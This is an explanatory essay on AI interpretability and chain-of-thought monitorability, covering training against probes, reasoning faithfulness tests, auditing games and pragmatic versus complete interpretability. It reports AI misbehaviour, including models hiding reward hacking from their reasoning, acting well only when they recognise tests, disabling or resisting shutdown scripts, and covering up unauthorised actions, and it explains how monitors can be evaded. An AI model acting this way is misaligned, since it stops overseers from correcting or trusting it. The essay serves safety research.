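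The sparse model is also useful for testing explanation tools, because its true components are known. Transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, recovered the neurons' output directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct the layer's output. This is a reason to prefer transcoders for ordinary models too, if the features of those models resemble the features of this small model, which was trained on children's stories.

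## Explanations that training can distort

Madsen et al. and Gao et al. changed how models train to make them easier for people to read. A bank could take a more direct approach by running an explanation tool on its loan model throughout training and adding a penalty whenever the tool finds that birthplace affects the score. If the penalty falls to zero, either the model has stopped using birthplace or the tool has stopped detecting its effect.

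An explanation method is robust to training if it keeps giving true answers when developers train a model on its output. Hubinger's example in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* is a model that cares about gold coins. Its developers have a tool that correctly detects this, and they add the tool's result to the loss:

L = L(task) + λ·T

Here T is high when the tool detects an interest in gold coins, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Gradient descent lowers the total, but T can fall while the model's interest in gold coins stays the same. If the tool were robust, a low T would still mean that the interest was gone.

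A tool that works well on ordinary models may not be robust. Suppose training could produce any of 1,000 models, 900 of which care about gold coins, and the tool misses 5% of those 900. It would pass those 45 along with the 100 that don't care about gold coins, so almost a third of the models that pass would be bad. Training could do worse than a random choice among the passing models, because it settles on whichever one is easiest to reach.

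In 2022, Hubinger thought there had been essentially no progress on this problem. He suggested starting with a measure that researchers associate with copying heads, the attention heads that copy earlier tokens to the output. Researchers could train a small model until every head scored as a copying head, then check whether the model did nothing but copy.

### Eight levels of transparency

Hubinger set out eight levels of transparency that researchers might reach, numbered roughly from easiest to hardest. The levels differ in how much of the model a method can account for and how well it deals with training.

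| What the method can do | For individual parts | For the whole model, if it isn't deceptive | For the whole model, even if it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the finished model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Stay accurate when developers train on its results | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it understands its training and behaves well to influence its outcome. Level 7 fills two cells because he suspects researchers can understand such a model only by following its training. He expects progress along the training axis to be easier than progress towards explaining whole models.

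At level 6, he would begin to think that solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) was within reach. Developers could then train a model so that no part of it had some unwanted property, as long as the model never became deceptive. They might also prevent deception indirectly, by training away something it requires, such as the ability to plan far ahead. This would fail if a model could become deceptive without that ability. Levels 4 and 5 are harder to use safely because they don't let developers check that a model isn't deceptive.

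Hubinger ranks level 6 below level 7 because he thinks gradient descent is an easier adversary than a deceptive model. Gradient descent is a simple process that takes small local steps, which researchers at level 5 could understand, while a deceptive model might plan as well as a person or better. He presents the ranking as a guess and acknowledges two reasons to expect the opposite. Gradient descent acts directly on the weights, which the model cannot do, and training usually takes far more computation than running the model.

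He also expects level 3 to depend on level 2. If researchers know why gradient descent changed a weight, they can tell whether the change made the model more readable or exploited a flaw in their tool. A commenter on the post disagreed, expecting the study of training to help very little. The commenter thought robust tools first need a reliable way to connect structures inside a network to the things in the world they represent. A tool that looks for birthplace in one fixed location can be wrong as soon as training moves the information. A tool that could recognise the information anywhere would avoid this problem.

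The modular-addition network partly supports the commenter, because Nanda and colleagues' progress measures could not have guided its training. But that was one small network, and nobody has shown that researchers could never follow training as it happens.

### Using explanations as feedback

Hubinger wants robust tools because he wants developers to train with them. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, made an early case for doing so, which Hubinger summarised in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Developers usually reward a model for its outputs, but a flaw may not show in any output they see during training. For example, a loan model could refuse the right applicants for the wrong reason. If developers could also give feedback on how the model reached a decision, they could reward it for using the right reasons.

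In making this argument, Olah and his co-authors also warned that a developer who optimises a model to look right in an interpretability interface may be misled by the result. Olah ranks auditing as the most important use of interpretability. An auditor inspects a model before release and rejects it if something is wrong, but a good result is weaker evidence if developers have already trained the model to look right in the auditor's tool.

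Several experiments in 2026 used internal signals in training anyway. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained probes on one model's activations and rewarded a second model when the probes rated the second model's claims as factually correct. Human checkers would be the ideal source of such feedback, but they are slow, and a large reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can fit them in many ways, some of which fail on new cases.

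*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar use of probes and sparse-autoencoder features to control a model's writing style. For each style, the researchers generated 1,680 prompts, each with one response in the style and one without it, and built all their tools from the same data. They then used the tools to filter the training text or adjust the reward.

The closest experiment to the gold-coin example is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trained language models to lower the scores of probes that detected harmful or dishonest behaviour. When the probes stayed fixed, the training loss could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests, as Hubinger had feared. However, new probes fitted to the trained model could still detect harmfulness. When the probes were updated throughout training, the models became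 safer and more honest, and new probes again worked afterwards.

This is encouraging, because the failure affected one fixed set of probes and left the information itself readable. But it isn't robustness in Hubinger's sense. An auditor needs labelled examples of the behaviour to fit a new probe, so the result offers little help with a fault that nobody has thought of. A probe also can't define a good response, and the researchers caution that improving the probe's score can produce responses nobody wanted.

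Both sides of the debate accept that training on an explanation can spoil it, and they could agree on some precautions. Developers can update the explanation tool as the model changes and judge the result with a tool that played no part in training. The researchers who trained against probes cite Nanda's view that both the benefits and the risks need more experiments.

### Testing written reasoning

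Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, called a chain of thought, without special tools, and researchers have measured its faithfulness more thoroughly than that of any other explanation that training affects. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as another intermediate representation that a model learns. Training shapes the text to lead to high-reward outputs. How well it also informs a reader depends on how much useful information happens to survive training.

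One way to test whether a model explains its reasoning faithfully is to add a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when researchers ask again with a note that a professor favours C. The note almost certainly caused the change, so a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, some neutral and some that a model ought not to use, such as an answer obtained without permission. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

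Other tests change the reasoning. Researchers can cut it off partway and ask for an answer immediately. If the answer is the same as before, the model didn't need the rest of the text. They can also insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on that step, although the model may have noticed the error and corrected for it. Lanham and colleagues used tests like these in 2023 and, according to AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?*, found that reasoning was more faithful in smaller models and on harder tasks.

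Hints and edits test different claims, much as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do for a list of features. A hint test measures whether the text mentions one known influence, while an edit measures whether the answer depends on the text. A model could follow its written steps exactly and still not mention the professor's note that led it to take them.

In a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak argues that researchers overstate the problem by using tasks that don't need written reasoning. On such tasks the model can work out the answer internally, and the text may play no part in producing it. He expects better results on long problems because, within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from an upper layer can reach the lower layers again only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A model with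 80 layers that needs 400 steps in sequence must therefore pass its results through the text at least four times. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls being able to read this text a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

The argument shows that something must pass through the text, but not that a person could understand it or that the text would include every influence on the answer. The low figures for hints therefore still matter. An applicant's foreign name might affect a chatbot's assessment of a loan within a single forward pass, so the chatbot wouldn't need to write it down.

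For someone watching for misbehaviour, a complete account may not be necessary. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can identify the properties of its behaviour that matter, such as whether it will do harm. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three kinds of test:

- An intervention test changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell that it affected the model's behaviour.
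- A process test checks whether a monitor can tell how the model reached its answer.
- An outcome-property test checks whether a monitor can identify some property of the output, such as an attempt to please the user.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. They judged leading models to be generally but not perfectly monitorable.

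### How ordinary training makes reasoning harder to read

Written reasoning can become less informative even if nobody penalises what it contains. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how different stages of a model's development affect how well it solves problems without writing reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. A high value of either is a bad sign for monitoring, though they describe both measures as imperfect proxies.

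Pretraining, the first stage, mainly affects a model's ability to reason without writing. Developers often measure its success by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.71 gives a perplexity of about 15, as if the model were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens each time. Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reasoned better without writing, and that some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Later stages, which include reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

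Their conclusion is troubling because developers want pretraining to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong user draganover collects further evidence of the same relationship and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. The post also mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Looping weakens Korbak's argument, since five passes through 80 layers would allow 400 steps before the model writes anything.

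Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the change in mathematics. ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, gives the main figures. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. These estimates represent a large increase in how much work a model can do without leaving a written trace.

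According to the institute, recent models are also better at controlling their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. ifeng adds that the institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

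In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that leading models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning, and called this good news. It found that control increased with model size but decreased with more training after pretraining. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the earlier trend evidently doesn't hold for every model or every kind of training. Some of the earlier optimism may also have come from a lack of measurements. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, but nobody knew because the benchmark for it didn't exist when Google released the model.

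OpenAI's system card for Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, similarly reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice has developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

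### When training grades the reasoning

Training a model against a monitor can make its reasoning less informative without removing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. For this reason, OpenAI aims not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a mismatch between the reward and what the developers want as another cause of less informative reasoning. It also lists causes that were already known. For example, the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so grading only the answers can change the reasoning too.

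Developers sometimes grade the reasoning by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with several of its models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy. Redwood Research, an outside organization, reviewed the evidence. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

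Google got a different result from a small experimental run, which Cheng quotes from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. At the start of training, 11.2% of the hacks went unmentioned in the model's reasoning, and by the end 36.4% did. In a comparable run where the grading did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the change. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's analysis, since the amount of pressure may have differed, and OpenAI expects monitorability to decline if the pressure is strong enough.

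Training can also make reasoning more informative. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. For one prompt, they generate several pieces of reasoning zᵢ, each with an output oᵢ, and compute

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | zᵢ) − log(average over k of p(oᵢ | zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output and every probability also depends on the prompt. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three alternatives. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reasoning says nothing about it and the reward is zero.

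The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model gets no information about what any particular monitor detects. It also penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, to discourage the model from giving words a private meaning. Training focuses mostly on the least informative reasoning, because a good average could hide a few very uninformative cases.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, after first training it to reason more briefly. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The overall score was the square root of the product of the two ratings. On a set of difficult science questions, brevity training lowered the average score from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56.3% of this loss while keeping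 80.2% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 23.6% of the loss on competition mathematics, which the new training did not include.

A model could score well on this scale with a complete and readable argument that it never used, so the ratings alone aren't evidence of faithfulness. The researchers report separately that the gains went along with more faithful reasoning. They also explain that the reward can rise either because the model reveals the strategy it was already using or because it switches to one that is easier to describe. A developer therefore can't tell from an improved score what the original model was doing.

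### Models that describe their own states

Researchers can also ask a model about itself, instead of reading what it writes while it works. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. The researchers recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to the model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed anything. They could check the answer because they knew which concept they had added. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

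Training can improve such descriptions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between things like flats or loans according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much quiet matters compared with natural light. The preferences never appeared as numbers in the training examples, but the model could report them fairly accurately when asked. Further training on correct reports made it more accurate, including on decisions that training hadn't covered. The researchers could check every report against the preferences used in training.

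A model's correct description of itself could still be a good guess from its past behaviour, made without access to anything internal. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's, using the same records for both. On simple tasks, the first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it had information the records didn't contain. The advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks.

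All these checks depend on researchers knowing the answer in advance or being able to observe it later. Nobody has correct answers to check against when a chatbot that assesses loans is asked whether it relies on birthplace. Its developers could train it on questions with known answers and hope that its honesty carries over to this question. If they rewarded it for denying that it used birthplace, they would have the same problem as in the gold coins example.

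## Whether a partial explanation is enough

Nobody has completely explained a large language model, and researchers disagree about whether anyone should try. Some want to keep taking networks apart until they understand everything in them. Others judge an explanation by what it lets people do, such as finding a hidden flaw, and will accept large gaps in it. Since December 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have announced that they are moving towards the second view.

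### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the first view. Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed message gives a little information, but together they may give a misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, someone who understands a model's mechanism can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it behaves well only while people are testing it.

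Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ from current ones. If developers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails. He thinks many of the less ambitious methods will certainly fail at some point.

Gao has no precise definition of full understanding, but argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. They could write explanations of a model's features, use them to simulate the activations, and check whether the model still works with the simulated values. They could also apply causal scrubbing to its circuits. The strongest tests that researchers can devise currently give every method a score of zero, so papers use weaker ones. Gao takes the zero scores as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic could equally conclude that the goal is very far away.

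He cites much smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while his team's sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because his team trained its models to be readable. He hopes researchers can build a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use what they learn to build a readable GPT-2.

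A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is impossible. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, that person would have to hold more detail in mind than anyone can. Even if they could take as long as they liked and look up only what is relevant, they would still need all the detail to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer. If a less certain answer is enough, the commenter sees little difference between this aim and the pragmatic one. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit makes it worth trying. The commenter also wants the research to continue, partly because it may apply better to future systems.

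### Neurons that looked unreadable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are less tangled than researchers believed, which would make full understanding a more realistic goal. Researchers who accept the theory of superposition untangle a network's mixed neurons, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before they study it. Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence that convinced the field of this theory.

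Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In 2019, he and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

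He then retrained the classifier with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car.

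Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes much of the apparent confusion to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

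The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His results for the retrained classifier are better evidence about well-designed networks than about the original, whose deep layers stay messy when he retrains it without changing its design.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for him. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about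 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

### What readable neurons leave unexplained

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. *Media Monitor* also reports a reply from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, however, Potts defends the field against the charge that it has produced no major innovations, and credits it with improvements to image classifiers and to alternatives to the transformer.

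Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because researchers can know what a neuron detects without knowing its part in the model's decisions. For example, knowing that a neuron detects the Titanic isn't enough to predict what the model will do with that information. Hilton's organisation also has an unusually demanding standard for understanding.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), goes further than the essay by testing whether descriptions of neurons predict when they will be active. It also reports that few neurons matter at a time. One Qwen model sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, the loss rose by 2.9%.

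A 2.9% rise in loss may be a bigger drop in ability than it sounds. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed had a final loss of 2.71, and a 2.9% rise would bring it to about 2.79. From their figures, the model must have reached that level after using between 27% and 82% of its training compute.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the larger model has roughly 35 times as many neurons. Larger models are therefore sparser, but anyone tracing one of their outputs has far more to read.

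testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to find harmful behaviours that nobody knew about, including in situations unlike the training data. The unread neurons matter more for that purpose. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2% to 4% is between 40,000 and 80,000 poles. An examiner who found no use of birthplace in the rest would still have to rule it out in those, and then in combinations of the readable ones.

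### DeepMind's change of aim

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. They were disappointed with what they and others had achieved. Back-up components make it hard to interpret the effects of removing a component, sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, and models built to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace leading ones. Models now also work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace. The team suspects that networks contain some readable structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It thinks nearly all the successes so far have come from the readable part.

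Its main example of the alternative is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented this recognition. When they subtracted the direction from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the pair of prompts.

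The 8% needs careful interpretation because, as the DeepMind team points out, the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused some of what the researchers saw. The team doesn't believe this happened, but says such experiments have to check for it.

The team's experience with autoencoders supported the same conclusion. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features, but it couldn't tell how much a lower error mattered. It learned more by trying to use them. The researchers had predicted that classifiers based on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were useful, though, for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such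 as that a model represents whether it has any information about a person.

The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real aim, and trying the simplest methods first. It took this approach when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied. They could explain the behaviour without looking inside the model because its reasoning was readable and they could test their explanation by changing the prompt. In follow-up work, another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

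The DeepMind team credits earlier critics, including Stephen Casper, with making similar arguments. Casper applies an engineer's standard, by which a method is good if it helps people find and fix faults in a model. By this standard, an autoencoder with lower error is no better than its predecessor unless someone can do more with it.

### Anthropic's change of aim

A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change, partly for different reasons. Its main aim had long been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

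DeepMind's team emphasised disappointing progress, while Lindsey emphasises new needs. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this and what in its situation led to the decision. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic's team wants to monitor activations directly.

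This somewhat weakens the case for DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods, such as reading the model's reasoning. DeepMind allows for more complicated methods when simple ones fail, but a team that only starts developing them at that point may have to wait before it can use them.

### Objections to judging by results

A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected that researchers can rarely predict where the most important discoveries will lead. Newton and Darwin couldn't have foreseen how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. It suggests exploring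 for about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the findings.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different problem. Interpretability methods take extra effort, yet they have to compete on results with methods that avoid that effort by not looking inside the model. The work that survives is whatever gets the best results, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team partly avoids this problem by allowing tasks that test understanding itself, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving people.

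A third objection, from a comment on Gao's post, is that training a model against a detector may only teach it to hide a fault. The commenter expects full understanding to have greater potential, because it could help developers correct the fault at its source and might be harder to fool, though nobody has yet shown the latter.

### Auditing games

Auditing games are the main practical test of partial understanding. One group gives a model a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group can check the findings against a known answer, which real audits lack.

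In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective. The model tried to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the models that grade outputs during training, even when users would not want it to. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model.

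The result shows that access helped, but not whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the fourth team had neither. The DeepMind team admires the study but points out that a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A flaw that arose from millions of ordinary documents might not leave evidence that is so easy to find.

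Researchers have since learned more from the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after further training gave them hidden behaviours. In some models, a particular trigger set off the behaviour. Others misbehaved much more broadly than their narrow training would suggest, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find what had changed. A bank that had adapted a general chatbot to assess loans could use this method if it also had the original version, but not to find a flaw that the original already had.

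However, auditors don't always need to look inside the model. In another kind of test, researchers try to extract secret knowledge from a model. The DeepMind team reports that the best method was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue.

Games also make it possible to estimate how much an unsuccessful search lowers the chance that a model has a flaw. Suppose one model in five has a flaw, and auditors find 75% of planted flaws and never raise a false alarm. Of 100 models, 20 have a flaw and the auditors miss 5 of them. They pass 85 models, so about 6% of those still have a flaw, down from 20% before the audit. That would be a worthwhile improvement for many purposes. But the calculation assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which could be badly wrong if a model tries to avoid detection.

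### Testing the developers instead of the model

This last possibility led Hubinger to propose a different kind of evaluation in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He distinguishes testing what a model can do from testing what it is trying to do. If a model hides an ability, developers can train it on the relevant task, and training will push it to do better. But a deceptive model that acts as its developers want is already doing well in training, so training does not push it to reveal itself.

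Hubinger therefore suggested evaluating the developers, who would have to show that they understand what sort of model they have and why training produced it. The more capable the model, the more understanding they would have to show. Behavioural tests would continue, partly to catch the first deceptive model so that researchers could study it. He also expected the public to find the demand reasonable, because in most industries people don't accept powerful products that their makers can't explain.

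Such an evaluation would have to meet two requirements:

- It must not depend on one method of understanding models, because methods change and developers would resist a standard that prescribed one.
- It must demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures.

Developers could meet Hubinger's standard without mechanistic interpretability, for example by studying training. But none of the tests he considered was good enough. Causal scrubbing accepts empty explanations and prescribes the form that an explanation must take. Developers can use any method to predict new behaviour, but they may succeed without the relevant understanding. Auditing games mostly measure how well tools distinguish between many different models. Success in them could support a claim that a developer's tools are reliable, but it doesn't prove that the developer understands the particular model it wants to release.

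The second requirement is particularly hard to meet because, as Hubinger noted, nobody had a clear example of understanding a model well enough to catch dangerous failures, so evaluators had no successful case to calibrate the test against. Because DeepMind and Anthropic have changed direction, their interpretability teams are less likely to produce such an example soon through complete reverse engineering.

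### Which decisions need more than a partial explanation

How much explanation is enough depends on what it will be used for. If the developer of the loan model finds neurons that predict an applicant's birthplace, they have enough reason to delay its release, even if they don't understand the rest of the network. They can then alter those neurons and measure whether decisions change. The bank can also explain one refusal without explaining every other decision.

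A partial explanation can also be enough to reject a claim that a model is safe. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone deciding whether to publish such a model's weights could act on this finding without a complete account of the model. If they had found no trace of the knowledge, the decision would have been harder, because the knowledge might have survived somewhere they hadn't looked.

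Partial explanations are weakest when a decision depends on something being absent from the whole model. The examiner's question about birthplace is one example, and a more serious one is whether a model would ever help attack a power grid. Nanda said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model to give "robust guarantees". If he is right, people making these decisions will have to rely partly on other safeguards, such as limiting what the model can do and having people check its actions. For a loan model, the bank could also remove address from the inputs, although other facts might still reveal where an applicant was born.

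The Alignment Research Center hopes to replace the guarantee with an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic failure. Its researchers would base the estimate on structure they recorded during training, even if no test had produced such a failure. A regulator could then set a limit on that probability, as regulators do for other dangerous technologies. The plan doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model, but the estimate would be too low if it missed the structure responsible for a rare failure. Developers would also train the model to lower the estimate, so the estimate would have to stay accurate under that training.
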